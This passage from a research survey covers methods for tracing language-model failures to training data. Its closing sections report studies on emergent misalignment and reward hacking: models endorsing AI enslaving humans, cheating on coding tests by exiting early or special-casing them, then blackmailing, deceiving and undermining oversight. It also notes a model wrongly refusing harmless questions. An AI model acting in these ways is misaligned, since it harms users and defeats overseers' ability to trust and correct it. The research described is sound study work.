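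The same method found six clusters in 363 conversation tasks given to five models. The largest had 162 tasks, mostly the longest conversations. Every model failed them, so there is no successful model to compare with the others to find a training cause. Only GPT-5.4 failed another 21 tasks, and Saban suspects the testing software. A cluster of ten tasks is more interesting for attribution, because DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded on all ten while the GPT and Claude models failed about 90% of the time. DeepSeek's training might explain the difference, but ten tasks are too few to rely on, and Saban treats the cluster as a hypothesis.

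### Searching for failure modes

Benchmarks cover only the failures their designers thought to test. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for others by writing new questions with answers it can check. Some questions explore new topics, and others slightly vary questions the tested model has already got wrong. The program groups the failures by the similarity of their descriptions, which cover both the question and the error. A language model then describes each group from a few typical failures and from borderline failures paired with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly.

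For Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeLLM found 19 groups of failures, compared with four from existing benchmarks, though 37% of the failures fitted no group. The paper defines a failure mode as failures that share "a common error mechanism or underlying cause", but grouping failures by description can't establish their cause. The pairs of failures and successes are better evidence because they show what has to change in a question for the model to get it right. They can identify what triggers a failure, but not which training caused it.

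Some weaknesses persisted through successive GPT and Mistral models. The developers may have reused the data that caused them, or the questions may be hard for any model of that period. Fine-tuning on the failures that ProbeLLM had found reduced similar failures, with the largest gains using about 150 to 200 examples. This doesn't show that a lack of such examples caused the failures, since extra training might also correct errors learned from other data.

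Researchers also use "signature" for the way a failure develops within one answer. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about each token as they reasoned. For some combinations of model and benchmark, early reasoning predicted failure best, which suggests that the model had settled on a wrong approach early. For others, predicting failure required the whole text. The predicted pattern held in 20 of 23 cases. The timing of a failure could add useful detail to a failure class, as neighbouring bases do for mutations, but two models could settle on a wrong approach equally early after very different training.

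### Non-negative factorisation inside a model

Similar wrong answers can come from different processes inside a model. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) try to separate those processes with a method called NPEFF. They calculate how small changes to the model's weights would alter its predictions on each example. Examples that rely on the same parts of the model should be sensitive to the same changes.

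For an example $x$, this sensitivity is a table called the Fisher matrix:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\mathsf T}\right].$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how quickly the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight, and $\mathbb{E}_y$ averages over the answers the model might give. A small change $\delta$ to the weights alters the predictions by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}F(x)\delta$, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. NPEFF then approximates the matrices for all the examples together:

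$$F(x_i)\approx\sum_j W_{ij}\,h_jh_j^{\mathsf T},\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0.$$

The examples correspond to tumours, the weights $W_{ij}$ to activities, and each matrix $h_jh_j^{\mathsf T}$ to a signature. Unlike a mutational signature, the direction $h_j$ may have negative entries. The form of the matrices also reduces the ambiguity found in tumours, where a blend of two signatures is another possible signature. A blend of two of these matrices generally can't be written as a single $h_jh_j^{\mathsf T}$, which rules out the simplest alternative solutions but doesn't guarantee that only one solution remains.

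Matena and Raffel tested the method mainly on SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million weights. One component was strongest on questions about losing weight quickly, and another on questions about the year someone died. People saw a common theme in the top examples of 78% of components for a topic-labelling task and 90% for a trivia task. They saw one in only 3% and 1% of random groups, respectively.

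To check that the model used these components, Matena and Raffel changed its weights in the direction of one component at a time. Across four tasks, this changed predictions on the component's top examples 12 to 45 times as much, on average, as predictions on random examples. The top examples weren't more sensitive to weight changes in general. Like a gene knockout, the test identifies parts of the finished model that matter for certain examples, but not the training data that produced those parts. Matena and Raffel also caution that it doesn't prove that the model follows a particular algorithm.

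Choosing the rank, or number of components, is as hard as it is for tumours. The fit to unseen examples kept improving from 32 components up to 2,048, as broad components split into narrower ones. Five random starts gave broadly similar results, but they differed more as the number of components grew.

One result bears on why models fail. In a sentiment task, SmolLM2 labelled only 63.8% of the examples correctly. But some of its components were most active on examples that shared a correct label, even when the model tended to predict the other label. A simple rule that added up the activities of these components was right 88.7% of the time. In many of these failures, the model had distinguished positive from negative text but did not use the distinction in its answer, though a judge who saw only the answers might have attributed the failures to missing knowledge.

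### Recovering a data mixture from a tokeniser

Some released files preserve a much clearer record of their training data than a model's failures do. One such file defines the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens before a language model processes it. Most developers build a tokeniser by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers often publish the ordered list of merges even when the model is closed, because customers use it to estimate their costs.

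Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this list to work out what mixture of text a tokeniser was trained on. If the tokeniser merged pair $m$ at some step, that pair must have been at least as common as every other pair $p$:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,m}\;\ge\;\sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,p}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of the data from category $i$, such as English or code, and $c_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges.

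An invented example shows how the inequalities narrow the possible range for $\alpha$, the share of code. Suppose that *t* followed by *h* occurs 60 times in a sample of English and 10 times in an equal amount of code, while a semicolon followed by a new line occurs 0 times in the English and 40 times in the code. If the tokeniser merged the semicolon pair first, then 40α ≥ 60(1 − α) + 10α, so α is at least 67%. Suppose the tokeniser later merged a pair that occurs 45 times in the English and 10 times in the code before a pair that occurs 10 times in the English and 25 times in the code. Then 45(1 − α) + 10α ≥ 10(1 − α) + 25α, so α is at most 70%.

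Real samples don't match the original data exactly, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues find the shares that violate the inequalities least using linear programming, a standard way to optimise a quantity under linear limits. They tested the method on tokenisers they had trained themselves. For mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 for random guesses. Five kinds of English text were harder to separate, with a typical error of about 1.3 points.

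As in refitting, the researcher supplies the categories and estimates only their shares, and the estimates are less accurate when the reference is wrong. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia samples as the reference for tokenisers trained on general web text raised the typical error from about 0.015 to 1.7 points. Leaving categories out also made the estimates worse, though they were still much better than guessing. The method works so well because each merge follows directly from the pair counts and later training doesn't change the merge list. A model's failures don't follow directly from its training data in this way, and later training can change them.

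Hayase and colleagues applied the method to commercial tokenisers and estimated that the training data for GPT-3.5's tokeniser were 63% code and the data for GPT-4o's were 39% non-English text. The models' own training data may have had different proportions. For the first Llama model's tokeniser, they estimated 23% books, but Meta reported only 4.5% books in the model's training data. They suspect that Meta trained the tokeniser on a different mixture. Llama 3's tokeniser begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, so most of its merge list reflects OpenAI's choices.

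### Recognising a model by its text

Models are easy to tell apart by how they write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on responses from five chat models released in 2024: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words, and about 92% when another model translated the responses into Chinese. Four sizes of the same Qwen model were harder to tell apart, with an accuracy of 59.8% against 25% for guessing.

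A classifier can recognise a model's writing without any information about how the model was trained. It may recognise Claude partly because Claude rarely used bold text or headings, but that doesn't explain why Claude wrote that way.

Two experiments link these differences to training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one base model, one on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. In these experiments, a model's style depended much more on its fine-tuning data than on its base model. The same might be true of a model's failures, but the experiments did not measure them.

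When a classifier labels one model's responses as another's, the first model did not necessarily train on the second's output. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's responses as ChatGPT's. Grok may have trained on text from ChatGPT, but the classifier could only choose among the models in its training data, just as a refitting program can only use the signatures in its catalogue. It also tended to label responses from Claude and Gemini as ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT may have had the most typical style. Nor do the labels establish the direction of influence. With ChatGPT left out, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Microsoft's Phi-4, although OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model in the test, months before Microsoft released Phi-4.

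### Shared errors and shared ancestry

Shared mistakes can suggest that two models have a common origin, but they may not be better evidence of one than shared style. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of them a vision model based on the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. A Google model and a Writer model, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed even more often. That result is a good reason to look for an undisclosed connection, which would explain it.

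Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Many of the errors came from attractive wrong options, which models with quite different training could all choose.

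*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six more, 36 of them agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement that strong is a reason to check the answer key, because an error in the key would look like a weakness that every developer had trained into its models.

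Programs that trace model ancestry use finer details than whether answers are right or wrong. PhyloLM borrows its method from genetics, treating prompts as genes and the first four characters of each response as a gene's variants. It uses how often each variant appears to calculate a genetic distance between models and build a family tree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that its own measure of how differently models generate text can predict correlated failures across 38 models. It compared this measure with PhyloLM on 30 models, and the two ranked pairs of models differently. So the models most closely related by one measure aren't necessarily the ones that another measure predicts will fail together.

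Other methods address narrower questions. *Stemma* (2026) uses only a model's responses to test whether it belongs to the lineage of a particular source model. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models using 250 forward passes (runs of the network on an input) per model, and treats the similarities as hypotheses for more targeted tests. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), an earlier program, MoTHer, can also recover which model came from which, but it needs the weights.

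Weights can show whether a developer built a model by modifying an existing one, which text can't show. Training a separate model to imitate the existing one's responses, called distillation, can produce similar behaviour, but only a modified model inherits the weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses the weights to calculate a score that separated modified copies from both distilled and independently trained models. The score doesn't show which of two related models came first. It also can't detect distillation, although a failure could spread that way.

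Knowing which models were fine-tuned from which can narrow the search for the cause of a failure. Suppose a developer fine-tunes model A to make model B, and another developer fine-tunes B to make model C. If B and C needlessly contradict users and A doesn't, the fine-tuning that produced B is the first place to look. That step may have used twenty data sets, though, and something in A's earlier training may also have been necessary. If an unrelated model has the same failure, its developer and B's may have used the same data set, or different data sets may have had the same effect, just as unrelated chemicals can leave nearly identical mutational signatures. To find out which data sets were responsible, someone would have to repeat the fine-tuning with one data set left out at a time.

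## Tracing failures to training data and retraining without it

Leaving out one data set at a time requires access to the data, and few developers publish theirs. One exception is Ai2, a non-profit research institute that released all the training data for Tülu 3, its fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The supervised fine-tuning data alone contain about 940,000 examples from many sources. Retraining without each example in turn would take about 940,000 runs, so researchers first need to narrow down which examples may have caused a failure. Murray and colleagues wrote one program to find failures and another to trace them to the data.

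### Finding failures with SURF

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) works on any model that answers prompts, including closed ones. The person running it writes a rubric that describes a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also needs a list of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took their attributes from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.

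In each round, SURF typically draws 360 random sets of up to five attributes, and a language model writes a prompt to match each set. The tested model answers, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is an unambiguous failure. SURF saves the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute $a$ a weight:

$$w(a)=\sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j].$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of saved prompt $j$, $A_j$ is its set of attributes, and $\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j]$ is 1 if the set includes $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a formal prompt about history scored 80 and a formal prompt about cooking scored 60. "Formal" gets a weight of 140, "history" 80 and "cooking" 60, so the next round draws "formal" half the time. Scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search tends to settle on a different kind of prompt, so Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches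 in parallel.

Because a search this persistent could easily turn up flukes, the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine experiments in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to every version. Failure rates were typically in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation, made failures much rarer. SURF's results without system prompts therefore probably overstate how often people using Claude in Anthropic's own apps would see these failures.

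Some triggers are very specific. In 20 trials of each wording, Haiku 4.5 always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern, and without Anthropic's training data they could not look for the examples that caused the errors.

### The four steps of TURF

Researchers could trace failures of Tülu 3 to its training data using TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features). The method starts from one failing prompt and its response, and looks for a feature of the prompt that the training data may have accidentally linked to the unwanted behaviour. Before this search, a language model describes every training example with ten attributes for the prompt and ten for the response. An embedding model turns each attribute into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings, such as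 "informal tone" and "casual register", get similar numbers. TURF then groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters.

Tracing a failure takes four steps:

1. TURF finds the crux, meaning the part of the response that makes it a failure. One judge model lists ten attributes of the response without seeing the rubric, and another picks the three most responsible for the failure. A single judge who saw the rubric tended just to repeat it, with attributes like "didn't follow instructions".
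2. For each crux attribute, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data, using cosine similarity.
3. It looks at the prompts that went with those responses and counts how many fall in each cluster.
4. It assigns each attribute of the failing prompt to a cluster and reports the attribute whose cluster has the highest count as the likely trigger.

In one example, a user asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model gave a long answer full of code. The cluster of prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits out of 1,000, and the cluster of Korean prompts had 3.

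A high count suggests a possible cause but doesn't establish it. TURF doesn't compare the count with how common the feature is in the whole data set, so a feature that most prompts share could score highly for any behaviour. The count also measures how many of the code-filled responses follow a certain kind of prompt, but what a model learns depends more on how often that kind of prompt leads to code. And TURF always reports a trigger from the fine-tuning data, even if the failure came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

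### What TURF found in Tülu 3

When a prompt used formal vocabulary, Tülu 3 sometimes answered with code that nobody had requested. TURF retrieved 1,000 training examples with similar code-filled responses, and 831 of them had formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" provides more useful evidence, because it shows how often a formal word came with code in training. It appears about 2,000 times in the fine-tuning data, and 85% of these uses are in a single coding data set, codealpaca.

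Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Only 220 of the 940,000 training prompts teach the model who made it, so TURF's count for questions about a model's creator was low, at 212 hits. Those 220 prompts, 0.02% of the data, seem to have been enough to change the model's answers about its competitors, so the size of a data set is a poor guide to whether it caused a failure.

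In another failure, Tülu 3 was less accurate on mathematics problems that contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. A set of mathematics problems called numinamath makes up 6.8% of the model's fine-tuning data. In numinamath, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of responses use sympy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it may invent the tool's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from a different source without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong.

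Murray and colleagues found a similar problem with formatting. Tülu 3's training data include tasks in which the model extracts a fact from a text, often answering with a single word. When they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of those tasks, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed little, so the new style hadn't simply made the questions harder.

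Some failures can be investigated more simply. For example, Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples in which the assistant refuses to give technical details of that phone.

### Retraining without the suspected examples

Rewriting prompts shows what triggers a failure in the finished model, but showing that specific data caused it requires an ablation, which means retraining without that data. Murray and colleagues did this for a failure related to Haiku's false rebuttals.

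Tülu 3's fine-tuning data include coconot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about inventions credited to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses say that the person didn't invent it. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had.

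The researchers trained models with different numbers of these 250 false-invention examples and different numbers of new examples that accept a true claim. The models rejected fewer true claims when the researchers removed the false-invention examples, or kept them and added enough of the new ones. In all cases the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, which is the behaviour the data set was meant to teach.

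They then repeated the test without the rest of coconot. The models had a lower background rate of rejecting true claims, so the 250 examples were not the only cause. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that data sets interact. The result shows that one failure can have causes in several parts of the data, but the lower rate would also fit causes that add up without interacting.

A simpler ablation tested why Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples pair a problem of this kind with the phrase, and 93% of the prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2 have a response that contains it. Models trained on data without the phrase never used it. When only some examples contained the phrase, how often the models used it depended on how many did and how many did not, as expected if the data cause the habit.

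Murray and colleagues report no such retraining for the code, identity or LaTeX failures. Those attributions are plausible, but they depend on correlations in the data and, for LaTeX, on a test of the finished model.

All of these attributions are to supervised fine-tuning data, but Tülu 3 then went through two more training stages. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The second was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues measured several learned habits after each stage and found that they generally persisted, but some grew stronger and others weaker, with no predictable pattern. The invented sympy output persisted even after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which should have penalised wrong answers. Since the retraining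 experiments did not include full reinforcement learning, they don't show how much a change to coconot would alter the final model.

### Influence functions

TURF relies on a language model's descriptions of the data, so it can miss anything those descriptions leave out. Influence functions instead use the trained model's weights to estimate how its behaviour would differ if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

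Let $\theta$ be the model's weights after training on $n$ examples, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. Training looks for weights that minimise the average loss. Now give example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises the average loss plus $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At the new minimum the slope is zero again, which requires the weights to shift at the rate

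$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. Let $f(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a false rebuttal. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of $f$ gives the influence of $z$, in the form that Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use:

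$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

A positive $I_f(z)$ means that more weight on $z$ would increase $f$. Removing $z$ removes its $1/n$ weight in the average, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I_f(z)/n$.

A simple example is a model with one weight that learns the average of its data. With the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and the loss $(\theta-x)^2/2$, training gives $\theta=5$, and $H=1$. If $f$ is $\theta$, the influence of the 9 is −(5 − 9) = 4. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower $\theta$ by 4/3, to about 3.7, but retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The predicted drop is too small because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be 0.1% of the true change.

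The formula is harder to apply to language models. For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ has 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite work showing that the standard fixes change the counterfactual that the formula estimates. The function $f$ also has to vary smoothly with the weights. A judge's verdict that a response is a failure doesn't, so researchers replace it with a measure such as the probability the model assigns to a typical faulty response.

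### Checking predictions against retraining

The best test of an attribution method is to remove some data, retrain, and compare the result with the prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid approximating $H$ altogether. They give every training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and calculate how the final measurement $f$ depends on each weight by working backwards through every step of the training run. For a set $S$ of removed examples, the predicted change is

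$$\Delta f(S)\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

To test MAGIC, a method that predicts how removing training data changes a model's losses, researchers removed random sets of 1% of the data, retrained the model each time, and compared the predicted and actual losses on test examples. The usual score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put all the retrained models in the right order. For Gemma-2B, a small language model trained to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

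This is the most accurate prediction of retraining so far, but the test was fairly easy. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so the predictions apply to one particular training run. They also removed a random 1% of the data, which changes a model much less than removing a whole data set chosen because it seems to cause a failure.

The formula also assumes that the effects of removing examples add up. In the invented example where data sets A and B together cause 110 failures, removing A alone prevents 70 and removing B alone prevents 80. Even if a method predicted both numbers perfectly, adding them would give 150 prevented failures when there are only 110 to prevent. A sum of influences therefore has the same weakness with interacting data sets as the equation $M\approx PE$.

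Methods that use less compute are less reliable. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a grammatical pattern, to confirm that the model learned the pattern from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions could find them. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", only 30% did, compared with 100% for BM25, a standard search method based on shared words. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

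For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the figure was at most 35%. When the researchers retrained a model without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, and without many that mention only one, its accuracy fell only from about 20% to about 17%. A model can partly work out a fact from sentences that don't state it.

Attribution is even harder when many documents contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in only one, but it found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50 with different wording. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%. Fine-tuning data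 often contain many similar examples, such as coconot's 250 false inventions, and removing any one of those would probably change very little because the model would learn the same thing from the others.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the standard loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient of the standard loss is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the standard gradient is a hundredth as large. After training, the model is confident about the tokens that state the fact, so those tokens contribute very little. When the researchers switched to the log-odds loss and scored each document only by its highest-scoring tokens, they found a larger share of the correct documents, an increase of 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, the log-odds loss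 improved results after retraining by up to 4.9 times.

### Removing influential examples to change behaviour

Developers care less about a document's rank than about whether removing it fixes the failure, and the evidence on that is mixed. Luo and colleagues studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises like those in coconot. In four models, they deleted or doubled the weight of the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. When they instead rewrote the responses in the same examples, the models' behaviour changed strongly in whichever direction they chose, and more than when they rewrote random examples. Influence functions had therefore found prompts that are useful for teaching the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the original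 responses to those prompts had caused it.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, had more success with models they had deliberately fine-tuned on harmful advice. About 45% of these models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each condition, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The reduction was modest, probably because the remaining advice had much the same effect. Influence scores worked best for the model that had produced them, so a developer can't assume that two models have the same failure because of the same examples.

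A score based on one answer can also favour training examples that only share the answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as flattery. The simplest version scores each training example by how far the model activity it produces points in that direction. This version was about 20 times faster than influence functions and often worked about as well.

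The best result for a failure that nobody planted uses a similar idea. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examines OLMo 2 7B, another open model from Ai2. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when they came with an instruction about style or format, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between its old and new responses. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the preferred and rejected responses matched this difference. Many of the top pairs preferred a harmful answer to a refusal.

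The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO each time:

| Change to the training pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the preferred and rejected responses | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, this method beat both a gradient-based method and a judge model that ranked pairs by toxicity, although both of those did better when only a few pairs were removed. It cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500. Removing the pairs didn't hurt the model's scores on mathematics or instruction-following tests. The pairs were an important cause of the harmful responses, but not the only one, since more than a third of those responses remained. The last change is less informative about causes, because omitting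 four models' responses also alters many other things about the data.

Retraining is the most compute-intensive step. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining. Developers of much larger models could run only a few such checks and would have to choose them carefully.

### How data attribution differs from NMF

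NMF doesn't use the training data, so someone has to guess which data caused each group of failures it finds. Data attribution starts with one model and its training data, and returns a ranked list of training examples that a developer can read, remove or rewrite. It can therefore be used to investigate a failure that occurs in only one model, where NMF is of little use.

The influences form a table with a row for each test prompt and a column for each training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) calls this table the influence matrix. Its entries can be negative, so unlike NMF, it can represent training examples that prevent a failure. Goodfire sorted a similar table into clusters and found both examples that promote a failure and examples that prevent it. One cluster linked harmful requests to training pairs that preferred a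 harmful answer. Another linked them to pairs that preferred a refusal, which should have taught the model the opposite of what it learned.

The influence matrix also avoids the problem of multiple solutions, because each entry has a single correct value once the training run is fixed, even if that value is hard to calculate. If a developer has always used two data sets in the same proportion, no table of failure counts can separate their effects, but influence functions can estimate each effect separately and retraining can test each one.

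The two approaches could be combined. MAGIC needs one backward pass through the whole training run for every behaviour it measures, which would take too much compute for thousands of failures. Chen and colleagues point out that a single pass can also measure any weighted sum of behaviours. A developer could use a signature's proportions as the weights and find, in one pass, the training examples that most affect the whole group of failures. NMF would provide the candidate groups, and retraining without the highest-ranked examples would test whether the failures in a group have a common cause.

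## Models trained with a known cause

Researchers can train a model on data with a known defect and record which failures follow, much as biologists treat cells with one mutagen. The controls are copies of the same model trained on similar data without the defect. Retraining without suspected data, by contrast, tests a cause that someone has already proposed.

### Narrow training with broad effects

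In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a judge model scored the answers for harm. About 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate for GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

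Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control. One learned from secure code and another from examples of complying with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned models, but with prompts that asked for it explicitly, for example for teaching. None became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because only the requests differed, which shows that insecure code was not enough by itself. They suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. These failures needed both the flawed code and a request that gave no legitimate reason for it, just as the skin-cell mutations needed both arsenic and ultraviolet light.

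Many other data sets have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment to a similar degree, but correct answers did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment, so a high rate of misaligned answers isn't enough to identify the subject of the bad data or even the stage of training that caused the misalignment.

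Developers could also produce this failure without any bad examples, through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test and returning the answer it required. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Their misalignment scores, which covered behaviour such as blackmail and framing a colleague, rose as the cheating began. Models that never learned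 to cheat showed no such rise.

When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. This matches Betley and colleagues' third control, although Jose and Stastny mention another replication in which such prompts had no measurable benefit.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same message in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. The effect of a training step can therefore depend on earlier data, and the model's stated opinion of cheating did not reliably predict that effect.

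### Whether finer measurement separates the causes

A single misalignment rate can leave out a lot about a model's behaviour, just as a tumour's total number of mutations leaves out which kinds of mutation it has. In Wang and colleagues' version of the reward hacking experiment, models that learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they deceived users, invented facts and undermined oversight more often.

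Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that different training data produced different profiles. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended illegal acts less often than those trained on obviously wrong ones.

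The researchers also looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into often interpretable features. One feature, which normally responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Other features varied with the training data. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active after training on obviously wrong advice, and one for understatement was more active after training on subtly wrong advice. The common feature may work like the shared repair step proposed for SBS5, which turns many kinds of damage into one signature, while the other features preserve some information about the source.

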